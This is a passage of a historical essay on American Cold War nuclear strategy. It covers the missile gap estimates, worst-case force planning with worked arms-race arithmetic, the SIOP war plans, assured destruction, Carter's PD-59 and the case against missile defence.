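| September 1961, majority | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |

Kaplan gives the actual number of Soviet ICBMs in 1961 as four.

The Air Force's figures were the highest every time. It also stood to gain most from a large Soviet force, because it would operate most of the American missiles bought in response. Bird and Bird attribute the worst exaggerations to the service likely to benefit from them. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so their lower figures may have been self-interested too. But competition for budgets does not explain why even the lowest August 1960 forecast for 1961 was about twelve times too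 high, or why the CIA, which bought no missiles, overestimated by more than the Army did.

Soviet deception encouraged the belief in a missile gap. Naftali says that after visiting the United States in 1959, Khrushchev chose to cut conventional forces, put the savings into the civilian economy and into missiles that were still years away, and bluff in the meantime. The historian John Prados adds that a US Army colonel working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff was spying for Khrushchev and had access to the US estimates. If Khrushchev saw those estimates, he knew how well the bluff was working.

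The analysts who prepared the estimates also used Wohlstetter's kind of analysis. In 1960 they calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need for an opening salvo against the American bomber bases, to try to gauge how many it meant to build. They then rejected the results as too sensitive to their assumptions. In MacKenzie's terms this is generic performativity, and by the analysts' own account it had little effect on the numbers they estimated. They used the same idea to explain why those numbers mattered, by working out when each projected Soviet programme would be able to cripple the bomber bases. The programme projected by the Air Force would be able to do so by about the middle of 1961.

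A cruder assumption about Soviet aims may have done more to inflate the estimates. Kaplan says that CIA analysts hesitated to report only a dozen missiles, even as the evidence pointed to that number, because everyone was sure that the Soviet Union aimed to disarm the United States, and a dozen missiles could not do that. The Army's intelligence chief complained in 1960 that his colleagues were dismissing negative evidence, which led to "unrealistic over-estimation". But he too was willing to plan for a larger force than he believed existed. He thought that the Soviet Union had only an emergency ability to launch a few ICBMs at the start of that year, but still considered it "prudent to assume", for planning purposes, that it had an operational force.

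### How two cautious planners can race

McNamara later explained how his department decided the size of the American force in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*. His staff estimated how many American weapons a well-executed Soviet attack would destroy, then added the number the United States would still need to do unacceptable damage in return. If both sides plan this way, each can lead the other to build more weapons even though neither wants more than the ability to retaliate.

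Suppose each side wants 200 missiles to survive an attack, and each enemy missile would destroy half a missile on average. A side that faces *M* enemy missiles then needs 200 + 0.5*M*. If both sides start with 200 and estimate accurately, each needs 300. When both have 300, each needs 350, and then 375. The increases shrink, and both settle at 400, because an attack by 400 missiles would destroy 200 and leave the required 200.

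Now suppose that each side overestimates the other by 20 per cent. They settle at 500. If each believes that the other has twice as many missiles as it really has, each always wants 200 more than the other has, and they never settle. The last row of the table assumes that both sides still double their estimates but have hardened their missile sites, for instance by putting missiles in concrete silos, so that each enemy missile destroys only a tenth of a missile:

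| | Start | First round | Second round | Third round | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | 200 | 300 | 350 | 375 | 400 |
| 20% overestimates | 200 | 320 | 392 | 435 | 500 |
| Doubled estimates | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | never |
| Doubled estimates, hardened sites | 200 | 240 | 248 | 250 | 250 |

In general, suppose each side wants *S* missiles to survive an attack, each enemy missile destroys *k* missiles, and each side estimates the other's arsenal at *e* times its true size. Both sides then settle at *S*/(1 − *ke*) missiles, provided *ke* is less than 1. The closer *ke* is to 1, the more missiles a given error adds. With *S* at 200 and *k* at 0.5, an overestimate of 20 per cent adds 100 missiles a side, while an overestimate of 80 per cent adds 1,600.

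A side that counts its rival's missiles correctly will still build more than it needed to if the rival overestimates. If only side A doubles its estimates, A settles at 800 missiles and B at 600, which is 200 more than B would have needed if A had also counted correctly.

An overestimate can also become more accurate because someone acts on it. Suppose both sides would have settled at 400 missiles, but A becomes convinced that B will have 600 and builds 500. B counts A's missiles correctly and builds 450. A's forecast is now 150 too high, but it would have been 200 too high if A had ignored it, so this is a modest case of Barnesian performativity.

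Planners can get the same result without overestimating anything. On 5 December 1962, a White House tape recorded McNamara advising Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces "and double it and buy it", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). In the example, the requirement is 200 + 0.5*M* missiles, so doubling it gives 400 + *M*. If both sides followed this rule, each would always want 400 more missiles than the other had, even with perfect intelligence. With hardened sites, each side would stop at 500.

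The example leaves out a good deal, including money, bombers and an attacker's diminishing returns from sending more missiles at the same target. But it separates two recommendations that people often treat as one when they blame worst-case analysis for the arms race. Building more missiles, as the Gaither committee urged, raises the enemy's requirement as well as one's own force. The committee also called for better protection, which lowers *k* and so reduces how strongly each side has to respond to the other. Wohlstetter warned against "confusing deterrence with matching", and his test gives a government a reason to spend on silos and submarines, which do not threaten anyone merely by surviving.

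McNamara accepted that this applied to the other side's missiles too. When the columnist Stewart Alsop told him that the CIA believed the Soviets were beginning to harden their missile sites, and called it a mess, McNamara answered "thank God". He reasoned that a Soviet leader with 300 vulnerable warheads, facing thousands of American ones, might fire them early in a crisis for fear of losing them. Alsop printed the remark, and Senator Everett Dirksen demanded McNamara's resignation, perhaps jokingly. Few politicians could have defended a policy of welcoming better-protected Soviet missiles, even if it followed from the analysis.

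### Why the United States bought a thousand Minutemen

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1958 and 1960. "I want us to err on the side of security", he said of the uncertain figures. McNamara recalls that it took him three or four weeks in office to find that the gap was in America's favour. He recalls that the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads at the time and the Soviet Union about 300.

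The United States continued its buildup. In his 1967 speech on mutual deterrence, McNamara counted 1,000 Minuteman launchers in underground silos, 656 launchers on Polaris submarines, and about 600 bombers. The missile launchers alone outnumbered the Soviet ICBMs in the September 1961 estimate by at least 66 to 1. This comparison is a little unfair, because the figures are six years apart and the Soviet force had grown by 1967.

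The missile gap cannot directly explain a force of this size. McNamara was ordering 1,000 Minutemen by the spring of 1962, after the satellites had disproved the gap and he had stopped believing in it. But according to Bird and Bird, the earlier alarm over Sputnik led the government to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and the new administration inherited the results.

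McNamara's own explanation is worst-case analysis. "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case", he said in 1967. He explained in the WGBH interview that new missiles took five to seven years to arrive, so he had to plan against the force that the Soviet Union might have by then, which nobody could know. His staff estimated how many missiles Soviet industry could build. He chose what he called "the most probable worst case" from their estimates and recommended 1,000 American missiles. Carl Kaysen, the White House aide who had proposed the limited first strike during the Berlin crisis, thought that about 400 would be enough. McNamara supposed that Kaysen had used the most probable case instead, and conceded that he "may well have been right".

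McNamara admitted to a second margin of safety. He was certain that the damage he set as the standard for deterrence was far more than Soviet leaders would have accepted, so the United States bought "a much larger force than we needed for deterrence". He had made cautious assumptions about both what the Soviet Union might build and what would deter it, and together they enlarged the force more than either would have alone.

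There is good evidence that McNamara got this way of thinking from RAND. He recruited Charles Hitch, Alain Enthoven and Henry Rowen from there and called them his tutors in nuclear strategy. Rowen had co-written the base study with Wohlstetter. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* describes early calculations that used high and low estimates of Soviet strength to find the force needed "to destroy an attacker after we absorbed a first blow". This is Wohlstetter's test, so McNamara's account does not rest on his memory alone.

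It is less clear whether the test determined the number. The tape from December 1962 suggests that McNamara's method was much rougher than the one he described in the interview, since doubling whatever "any reasonable person" would call sufficient requires no estimate of Soviet factories. He was also under pressure to buy far more missiles. The general commanding the Strategic Air Command spoke to Kennedy of the day "when we get the 10,000 Minutemen", a request the Air Force chief had cut to 3,000. McNamara remembered constant pressure from Congress as well, and he served a president who had won office by accusing the Republicans of falling behind. He may have chosen 1,000 as the lowest figure he could defend, and then used worst-case analysis to legitimate it. The method suited that purpose because Soviet industry's output over seven years was uncertain enough to justify many different numbers.

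The same reasoning helped him refuse the larger requests. In November 1962 he told Kennedy that the Air Force wanted some of its missiles for a first-strike force, and advised against it because he did not think any number of missiles would provide a first-strike capability. A planner who wants to be able to disarm the enemy must add missiles whenever the enemy does, whereas one who only needs a fixed number to survive an attack can stop when the force is large enough.

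Worst-case analysis probably raised the American force above what McNamara would otherwise have recommended. The difference of 600 missiles between his figure and Kaysen's is a rough upper limit on that effect. He would probably have recommended some of the 600 anyway to satisfy Congress and the Air Force. He might also have recommended more missiles if he had had no theory for deciding how many were enough.

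### Did the United States always overestimate?

By 1967 McNamara believed that American and Soviet plans drove each other. "Actions – or even realistically potential actions" on one side, he said, "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". His main example was missile defence, which he thought would lead the Soviet Union to build more offensive missiles. Critics of the arms race combined this idea with the history of the missile gap to argue that the United States habitually exaggerated Soviet plans, built too much, and forced Moscow to catch up.

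Wohlstetter attacked that argument in the magazine *Foreign Policy* in 1974. He called the action-reaction theory a "portentous tautology". He also compared 51 American predictions made in the 1960s about Soviet strategic forces with what the Soviet Union actually deployed, and found that most were too low.

Other documents from the 1960s fit his finding. In a mid-decade profile of McNamara, The New Republic reported that the Russians "seem to have dropped right out of the arms race". *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace*, a newspaper report from the same period, estimated that they had 400 or 500 ICBMs and were aiming for somewhat fewer than the planned American total of 1,050. In the draft memorandum on the 1968 budget that compared Minuteman with Polaris, McNamara raised the official forecast of Soviet launchers for that year from 514–582 to 600–700. *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*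 (2016), the script of a 1968 broadcast, reported that the number of Soviet ICBMs had more than doubled in twelve months and might match the American total.

Even McNamara's worst case looks less extravagant in this light. According to the September 1961 estimate, which gave no forecast beyond mid-1963, the Soviet Union could add 100 or possibly 150 launchers a year after that. At the faster rate, the 125 launchers listed as possible by mid-1963 would grow to 875 by mid-1968, close to the number the Soviet Union seems to have built.

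The missile gap and Wohlstetter's 51 predictions cover different years, so they are consistent with each other. American intelligence overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles until 1961 and then tended to underestimate them. Analysts embarrassed by the gap may have overcorrected, or the Soviet Union may have changed its plans. In either case, the United States did not always overestimate, and overestimates made after 1961 cannot be the main cause of the later American build-up.

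However, predictions can be too low even when the two sides are reacting to each other. In the example with accurate counting, both sides start with 200 missiles. If each assumes that the other will stay at 200, each builds up to 300 and then discovers that the other has 300 as well. Both forecasts were too low because the forecasters ignored the effect of their own side's building. One would therefore expect a record of underestimates from an arms race in which each government counts correctly but fails to allow for the other's response.

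It is also what one would expect if the Soviet Union was carrying out plans of its own that American analysts had failed to discover. The September 1961 estimate provides some support for this, since even after cutting its figures so sharply, the majority believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable. According to Arms Control Wonk, Harold Brown, a later secretary of defense, similarly observed that Moscow kept adding weapons whether the United States was adding them or slowing down. But Soviet leaders could see 1,000 Minutemen going into silos, which gave them reason to want more missiles whatever American analysts forecast. Naftali says that Russian records show they feared an American attack and were not seeking the ability to strike first.

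The American side of the loop is easier to check. If the United States had simply applied McNamara's sum each year, it would have ordered more launchers as the Soviet force grew from a handful to near parity. Instead it stayed at 1,000 Minutemen, and long after leaving office McNamara told his interviewer that the number had not changed. The United States responded in other ways, chiefly by putting several warheads on each missile, so the count of launchers understates the competition. But McNamara's formula for surviving a first strike had not committed the country to adding a missile for every new Soviet one.

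## Deterrence theory and the actual war plans

McNamara's reasoning about surviving a first strike influenced how many missiles the United States bought, but not their targets. Military planners set the targets in a secret document, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), while presidents and defence secretaries explained nuclear strategy to the public in speeches and annual reports. A theory could therefore change how officials described the strategy without changing the plan. The government has never released a SIOP, so historians reconstruct each version from briefings, official guidance and internal histories.

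### The first integrated plan

Until 1960 each American command chose its own nuclear targets, and several commands often chose the same one. The Strategic Air Command planned to hit about half of the targets. In August 1960 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a single plan, SIOP-62, which took effect the following April. The fullest description of it is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for President Kennedy.

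The planners started with more than 80,000 potential targets, cut them to 3,729 installations, and covered these with 1,060 aim points. American forces could launch 3,267 weapons if they had 14 hours to prepare, and the forces on alert could launch 1,685 with 15 minutes' warning. The plan's 14 options differed only in how long the forces had to get ready. Kennedy could order commanders to spare some countries or types of target, but the chiefs warned him that this would carry "grave risks" because they had designed the plan "for execution as a whole".

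Under the US war plan, a Russian city the size of Nagasaki would be hit by three weapons with a combined power 12 times that of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, according to the National Security Archive. Kaysen's memo proposing a smaller first strike, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), reported that the alert force alone would kill 37 per cent of the Soviet population and the full force 54 per cent. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) adds estimates of 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish deaths. Eisenhower, who had approved the approach, reportedly said the plan frightened the devil out of him.

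The choice of targets followed a military study, number 2009, which compared attacks mainly on military targets, attacks mainly on cities and industry, and attacks on an "optimum mix" of both. Study 2009 found shortcomings in the first two options and no major ones in the mix, which Eisenhower approved in February 1960. About 800 of the aim points were military.

This was generic performativity, since officials used the study to write the plan. But Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, thought SIOP-62 resembled the Strategic Air Command's earlier plans, so the study may not have changed much. There is even less reason to credit the civilian theorists, because the chiefs wanted a single plan mainly to stop their commands from duplicating one another's work, which didn't require a theory of deterrence.

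### The "no cities" strategy

Kennedy's officials set out to change the plan almost at once. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, McNamara put a review of basic nuclear policy at the top of a list of 96 tasks. He gave it to Paul Nitze, who passed it to Henry Rowen, who passed it to Daniel Ellsberg, with William Kaufmann consulting. Rowen, Ellsberg and Kaufmann had all worked at RAND. The website is a weak source, but official records fit its account. In May 1961 McNamara asked the chiefs about adding options to the war plan, and Lemnitzer replied that they agreed with the aim of greater control (*Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara*, 1961).

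The options were based on a strategic model expressed in words. If the United States attacked only military targets and kept enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities, Soviet leaders would have a reason to spare American cities, because they would still have their own to lose.

New guidance reached the planners on 30 October 1961. The Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) describes the five options they built into the next plan, SIOP-63:

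| Option | Circumstances | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| I | The United States strikes first to pre-empt an attack | Nuclear forces |
| II | The United States strikes first to pre-empt an attack | Nuclear and other military forces |
| III | Warning that an attack is under way | Nuclear forces |
| IV | Warning that an attack is under way | Nuclear and other military forces |
| V | Warning that an attack is under way | All of these, plus cities and industry |

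Without this guidance and pressure from McNamara's office, SIOP-63 would probably have looked much like SIOP-62, and the evidence for this is unusually good. General Thomas Power, who ran both the Strategic Air Command and the planning staff, said in February 1961 that the old instructions were good enough for the next plan. In July he offered to go ahead with them if nothing new arrived by August. In September the chiefs were still warning Kennedy against "an excessive number of options".

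This is the clearest case of effective performativity in the history of the war plans. The planners followed the theory closely when they separated cities from military targets and tried to hold back the weapons assigned to the cities. Kennedy disliked rigid plans of every kind and might have demanded more choices without any theorist's help, but a general wish for choice doesn't explain those two features.

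When McNamara gave his "No Cities" speech in the summer of 1962, he was announcing a change that officials had ordered months earlier in the guidance. He said the strategy gave an opponent "the strongest imaginable incentive to refrain from striking our own cities". He also spent much of the speech telling European allies that small independent nuclear forces were dangerous and that the alliance needed central control, so the public doctrine had a diplomatic purpose that the secret options did not.

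Barnesian performativity would have required Soviet leaders to plan to spare American cities in return, and there is no sign that they did. They might not even have recognised the offer, since the chiefs had told Kennedy that so many military targets lay near cities, and fallout would spread so widely, that Soviet observers might be unable to tell a limited attack from a total one. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) quotes official estimates that support this warning. A surprise attack on both military targets and cities would kill about 70 million Soviet citizens, and an attack on military targets alone, with weapons exploding at ground level, would kill 55 million.

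The options were also hard to use. Lemnitzer doubted that anyone would ever order Option III, and the planners assigned forces to it last. There were too few missiles to keep any in reserve. Vice Admiral Parker, who had been Power's deputy on the planning staff, did not expect communications to survive well enough for a president to control a war step by step.

### Assured destruction

McNamara soon stopped promising to spare cities and began to stress the ability to destroy them. In his 1967 speech, he said that 400 weapons could destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Those figures are often cited as the standard for assured destruction, but he did not present them as the minimum needed to deter an attack. Officials' own standards varied. The National Security Archive gives 30 per cent of the population as an example, while the Office of the Historian's *Editorial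 Note* gives 20 to 25 per cent. Both give half of industry.

The *Editorial Note* draws on a 1971 book by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked on these calculations at the Pentagon. They called the standard a judgement by McNamara that the president and Congress had accepted. Their office estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 15 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Another 100 would raise these figures to only 21 and 72 per cent, because the first warheads would already have hit the largest cities. Their method, systems analysis, could show where extra weapons would stop adding much damage, but neither it nor game theory could determine how much damage would deter a Soviet leader.

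Assured destruction helped McNamara resist the Air Force's requests for more missiles, but it had much less effect on the war plan. The Joint Staff reviewed the plan in June 1964 and kept all five options, none of which was an attack on cities alone. A president who wanted to answer a Soviet attack by destroying cities would have had to choose Option V, which also included all the military targets. The planners still put Soviet nuclear forces first and called cities and industry a "secondary concern". They wanted a 95 per cent chance of severe damage to the highest-priority nuclear targets and a 90 per cent chance for most others.

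The Joint Staff considered how to destroy the Soviet Union and China as "viable" societies, in McNamara's phrase. For the Soviet Union, they found that the existing goal of destroying 70 per cent of industrial floor space was enough. China was harder because 84 per cent of its people lived in the countryside. Killing 30 per cent of the population, or 212 million people, would have taken an "exorbitant" number of weapons. The staff therefore suggested a goal of destroying 30 cities and half of industrial floor space, instead of 50 cities and 70 per cent. The planners thus used McNamara's way of thinking, which is generic performativity, and it may have slightly reduced the damage they sought in China. The Soviet target list provides no evidence of a stronger effect.

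Planners also kept options in the plan after officials lost faith in the reasoning behind them. One argument for striking first was that it would limit damage to the United States. In September 1963 General Leon Johnson, who headed a secret group that studied the results of nuclear war, told Kennedy that nothing could prevent "unacceptable damage" if one broke out, but the pre-emptive options stayed in the plan. The U.S. Department of Defense file shows that in 1966 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs was still asking his staff to combine McNamara's "fragmented" statements on nuclear war into a single paper. By 1969 the smallest option in the SIOP would have sent about 1,750 weapons against Soviet nuclear forces, more than four times the 400 in McNamara's speech.

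Each superpower did become able to destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, much as the theory of assured destruction assumed. But this was mainly because the Soviet Union built more and better-protected missiles, so it isn't good evidence of Barnesian performativity.

### Carter's directive

In January 1974 President Nixon ordered planners to prepare smaller nuclear attacks. James Schlesinger, a former RAND analyst, carried out the order as defence secretary. Three years later President Carter and his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, found that most of the new options were still "massive". Carter had at first said that a single missile submarine carried enough weapons to destroy the Soviet Union, but on 25 July 1980 he signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which set out how the United States should prepare for a long nuclear war.

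Under PD-59, Jimmy Carter's nuclear targeting directive, the United States "must be capable of fighting successfully" if deterrence failed, so that its enemy would not achieve its aims and would suffer unacceptable losses. According to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), the first American strikes would fall mainly on military forces and command posts, while other weapons stayed in reserve. Staff officers would find new targets with satellites and other sensors, order strikes on them, and then check what was left. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, expected the search to take "days and weeks".

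Reporters soon learned of the directive, and their first stories suggested that American planners had until then aimed mainly at cities. The reporters had confused McNamara's public doctrine with the war plan, in which military targets had always come first.

Some of the reasons for the directive are known. A 1978 Pentagon review had concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war, and *Presidential Directive/NSC-59* (Carter, 1980) cited the growing Soviet arsenal. An election was also coming, and Odom pointed out that the Republican platform contained "a lot of nuclear war-fighting doctrine". The memo urging Carter to sign, reproduced in the White House's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, mentioned "sharp criticism" that the government was neglecting deterrence.

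RAND seems to have contributed the idea of "building blocks", groups of targets that a president could order attacked separately or in combination. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, used it in his instructions to the planners that October. This was effective performativity in written guidance, but the effect on the war plan is harder to judge because President Reagan replaced the directive within 15 months. Odom later wrote that "little or nothing of consequence" had come of it. He may have been too gloomy, since he had hoped to get rid of the SIOP, and the National Security Archive thinks the Nixon and Carter directives set the pattern for decades of planning.

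Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading Soviet expert, saw how the policy could make its own assumptions come true. American officials had inferred from Soviet military writing that Moscow believed in victory. He warned that Soviet officials reading American military writing could easily conclude the same about Washington, and that an "imitative response" might make matters worse. Historians have since found that Soviet military leaders did not think either side could win. The American inference was therefore false, like the initial belief in Merton's self-fulfilling prophecies, but there is no evidence that acting on it made it true.

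### Does game theory favour fighting?

Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, traces Carter's change of course to the logic of game theory. Amadae argues that this logic favours preparing to fight and win at every level of conflict, although many people associate game theory with mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can escape retaliation. On this account, American policy already followed that logic before Carter made it official.

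Two states that both want peace but cannot be sure of each other are in a stag hunt. In Amadae's account, Schelling concluded that strategists should model them as players in a prisoner's dilemma, as though each would prefer to exploit the other. But uncertainty alone does not change the payoffs, so the game is still a stag hunt, and reassurance about the rival can still lead a state to hold back. Strategists who confused the two games would have undervalued reassurance, as Amadae says, but they would have been misapplying the theory rather than exposing a flaw in it. She also accepts that the situation was no longer a prisoner's dilemma at all by the early 1970s, when both sides had forces that could survive a first strike and had agreed to limit them.

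Amadae then turns to the threat of retaliation. Once an enemy has destroyed American cities, killing millions of Soviet citizens would not bring anyone back. A president who calculated coolly, or had a conscience like Carter's, would not do it, and an enemy who knew this would not be deterred. This is sound game theory, because a rational player does not carry out a threat that has stopped being useful. But deterrence fails this way only if the enemy is nearly certain that the president will hold back. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that the attacker gets 3 from peace, 4 from an attack that goes unanswered and −100 from one that brings retaliation. If *q* is the chance of retaliation, attacking is worth 4 − 104*q*, so peace is the better choice whenever *q* is above about 1 per cent.

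Anger, confusion or advance orders could easily make retaliation that likely. In March 1964 President Johnson approved instructions that let commanders retaliate on their own if a Soviet nuclear attack cut them off from the president and his successors. So the threat of assured destruction can deter even when carrying it out would be pointless.

Amadae argues that the strategists' remedy was to plan for victory, because a president would have a reason to order an attack that might win the war. But limited attacks face the same difficulty. Suppose the Soviet Union makes a small nuclear attack. The United States gets a payoff of 1 if it accepts the loss, 2 if a limited reply ends the war on better terms, and −100 if the reply leads to all-out war. If *r* is the chance that a reply leads to all-out war, the expected payoff of replying is 2 − 102*r*, which exceeds 1 only when *r* is below about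 1 per cent. Brown, who helped to write the directive, thought nobody could guarantee that even a tightly controlled nuclear attack would stay limited. Game theory cannot show that the risk is small enough. The case for war-fighting therefore rests more on the belief that fighting a nuclear war can serve a purpose, which Amadae herself calls a fallacy, than on the theory.

The historical part of the thesis is the weakest. Amadae shows from the archives that Brzezinski's staff did much of the drafting and built on Schlesinger's work. But the drafters rejected Schelling's idea of using a few weapons for psychological effect and appealed instead to "the First Principle of War", which is to destroy the enemy's army or its ability to fight. Soldiers did not need game theory to learn that principle. At a meeting in April 1979, Brzezinski also agreed with the secretary of state that the threat to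 the Soviet population was what really deterred Moscow, so he probably considered that threat credible.

The dates also count against the thesis, because American plans had concentrated on military targets since at least 1960. Amadae acknowledges this, and quotes government analysts who wrote in 1980 that assured destruction had "never really been in force" as a doctrine for using weapons. Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, also accepts Dalkey's report that RAND had lost its enthusiasm for game theory by the 1960s. The Pentagon did write an imaginary Soviet war plan every year, giving Soviet forces the moves that American officers thought best for them, and Carter's advisers drew on it. Their use of the plan is generic performativity if a war game counts as a strategic model, but it is not evidence that the prisoner's dilemma changed the directive.

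### Politicians, planners and theorists

The historian Bruce Kuklick would not have expected to find such evidence. According to a review in *Origins* of *Blind Oracles*, his 2006 book on foreign policy intellectuals, many of their theories served only as justifications or scapegoats. In the 1950s the Air Force generally ignored RAND's suggestions unless they supported a request for more money. Much of the history of PD-59 fits this description, because an unpopular president needed an answer to Republican critics.

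The legitimation explanation fits SIOP-63 much less well, because legitimation needs an audience and hardly anyone was allowed to see the war plan. McNamara's office also made a reluctant staff spend about eight months assigning hundreds of aircraft different targets for different options. If he had only wanted to sound humane, he could have given the speech without changing the plan.

Gavin stresses that American weapons did not match the theory. In 1972 the United States signed the ABM Treaty and a first agreement to limit offensive missiles, and so seemed to accept that each side would remain vulnerable. It then spent hundreds of billions of dollars on nuclear forces that were faster, more accurate and harder to detect. A country that only wants to be able to destroy cities in retaliation has little use for such accuracy. Gavin thinks the United States wanted more because it had promised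 to defend distant allies and hoped to stop them from building their own bombs, and they might not have trusted a protector that accepted being as vulnerable as its enemy. McNamara's lecture to the Europeans in 1962 supports this explanation.

Amadae and Gavin discuss many of the same weapons. She thinks the United States bought them because it followed deterrence theory, while he thinks the theory cannot account for them. They disagree partly because they have different theories in mind. Gavin means the view that forces able to survive an attack are enough for deterrence, and Amadae means a general theory of rational choice. Strategists drew opposite conclusions from that general theory, so it does not explain why the government chose one policy over the other.

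The planners' routine explains some of the demand for more warheads and more accurate missiles. According to the National Security Archive, American intelligence kept finding more Soviet nuclear installations, planners added them to the target list, and the Pentagon then needed more warheads to cover them. Officers ordered to be 90 or 95 per cent sure of destroying each target would have wanted more accurate missiles whatever the theorists were writing.

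## From the 1960 arms control seminars to the ABM Treaty

Civilian strategists had more success with a treaty than with the war plans. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to defend their territory against each other's missiles. Strategists and scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had given a reason for such a promise around 1960, when they argued that defending cities against missiles can make war more likely and lead both sides to build more missiles.

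### Why a defence can be dangerous

In the earlier example, two sides settled at 400 missiles each, of which 200 would survive an attack. Suppose one side believes war is coming. If it waits, the enemy may fire 400 missiles at its cities. If it attacks the enemy's missiles first, the enemy can fire only 200 back. Those 200 would still ruin the side that attacked first, so it has a strong reason to keep the peace.

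Now give each side 150 interceptors, each of which stops one missile:

| | Missiles that reach a side's cities if it waits | If it strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| 400 missiles each, no defences | 400 | 200 |
| 400 missiles each, 150 interceptors each | 250 | 50 |
| 700 missiles each, 150 interceptors each | 550 | 200 |

With defences, a side can cut the number from 250 to 50 by striking first. Interceptors work best against the few missiles that survive a first strike, so they make a first strike more tempting. Each side knows that the other is tempted too, which gives both another reason to attack early.

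The last row shows where a build-up might end. To land 200 missiles in retaliation, each side now needs 350 of its missiles to survive, and by the rule in the earlier example both settle at 700. Each can then retaliate as hard as before, but each has bought 300 more missiles and 150 interceptors, and an attack on cities would be worse than without defences.

The argument assumes that interceptors work reasonably well and that both governments will pay whatever it takes to keep the same power to retaliate. It also applies only to defending cities. Interceptors around missile silos would help the missiles survive, so the enemy would gain less by striking first and neither side would need as many missiles. The argument therefore implies that governments should protect weapons before people, which is hard to explain to voters.

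### Cambridge, 1960

Academics from Harvard, MIT and nearby laboratories had been discussing arms control in seminars since about 1958. In 1960 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences organised a summer study on the subject and a special issue of its journal Daedalus, *Arms Control* (1960). In the issue's foreword, Jerome Wiesner complained that the seminars had suffered from a lack of reading material. Wiesner ran an electronics laboratory at MIT and soon became Kennedy's science adviser.

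The contributors discussed their drafts at a closed conference that May with about forty other people, including Wohlstetter, Rowen, Nitze and Harold Brown. Henry Kissinger wrote one of the articles, and Senator Hubert Humphrey, later Johnson's vice-president, wrote another. The ideas could therefore easily reach the government, and several of these people held office while it was deciding what to do about missile defence.

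In his own article, Wiesner explained "stable mutual deterrence", in which both sides have a second-strike capability and therefore have no reason to build a counterforce arsenal. He considered this second best to disarmament, but easier to achieve.

Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), a reprint of his article in the same issue, compared two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. A weapon that can kill civilians but cannot hit the enemy's missiles is useful for deterrence and gives neither side a reason to strike first. Arms control might therefore mean more weapons of some kinds. In a footnote, he suggested that American officials disliked civil defence partly because they believed it would open a new dimension of the arms race. If he was right, some officials had a version of the theorists' idea before the theorists published it.

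Schelling did not expect a treaty to put this thinking into effect. He thought a detailed agreement on which weapons were stabilising would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to negotiate. He put more hope in restraints that each side would observe as long as the other did, and he wanted the United States to explain its reasoning clearly enough for Moscow to follow it.

The summer study brought many of the same people together again. Arms Control Wonk's *Endless Summer* (2012) quotes a note recording Schelling's remark that an arms race "may be unlimited" if both sides prepare to strike first, but may level off if both build only retaliatory forces. Schelling and Halperin turned the summer's discussions into a book, *Strategy and arms control* (1961). The American Academy of Arts and Sciences claims in its own history, *Arms Control Projects*, that much of the thinking behind arms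 control in the early 1970s still rested on its 1960 work.

The seminars produced an argument that could be used against defending cities, but the group never agreed about missile defence. Edward Teller and Herman Kahn, who both contributed to the journal issue, later supported missile defence. So did the issue's guest editor, the mathematician Donald Brennan, who published "The Case for Missile Defense" in 1969.

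### McNamara's case to President Johnson

The government first refused to build a missile defence months before the summer study, so the theorists cannot take credit for that decision. The Army had been developing a system called Nike-Zeus since 1955, and by late 1959 it wanted 120 batteries at a cost of $13 to $14 billion. According to the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft memorandum from McNamara to Johnson, the interceptor was so slow that crews would have had to fire it before the atmosphere separated real warheads from lighter decoys, and the radars could follow only a few objects at a time. Eisenhower turned the plan down in his budget and asked for more tests.

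By 1966 the technical objections to missile defence were weaker. Nike-X, the successor to Nike Zeus, had a much faster interceptor and radars that steered their beams electronically. The Soviet Union was building a defence around Moscow, and Congress had voted money to prepare for an American one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff unanimously wanted to start deployment, but McNamara advised Johnson against it.

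They argued it out in front of the president in Texas that December, as *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966) records. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed to defend 25 cities for $10 billion and thought that Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives. McNamara replied with much the same reasoning as in the missile example, but counted deaths:

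1. If the Soviet Union did not respond to an American defence, an American first strike would kill 70 million Soviet citizens, and the retaliation would kill only 15 million Americans.
2. Soviet leaders could not accept this, so they would add missiles until they could again kill about 80 million Americans.
3. The United States would then have to expand both its defences and its own missile force.
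4. After two decades, each side would have spent $30 to $40 billion and be no better off.

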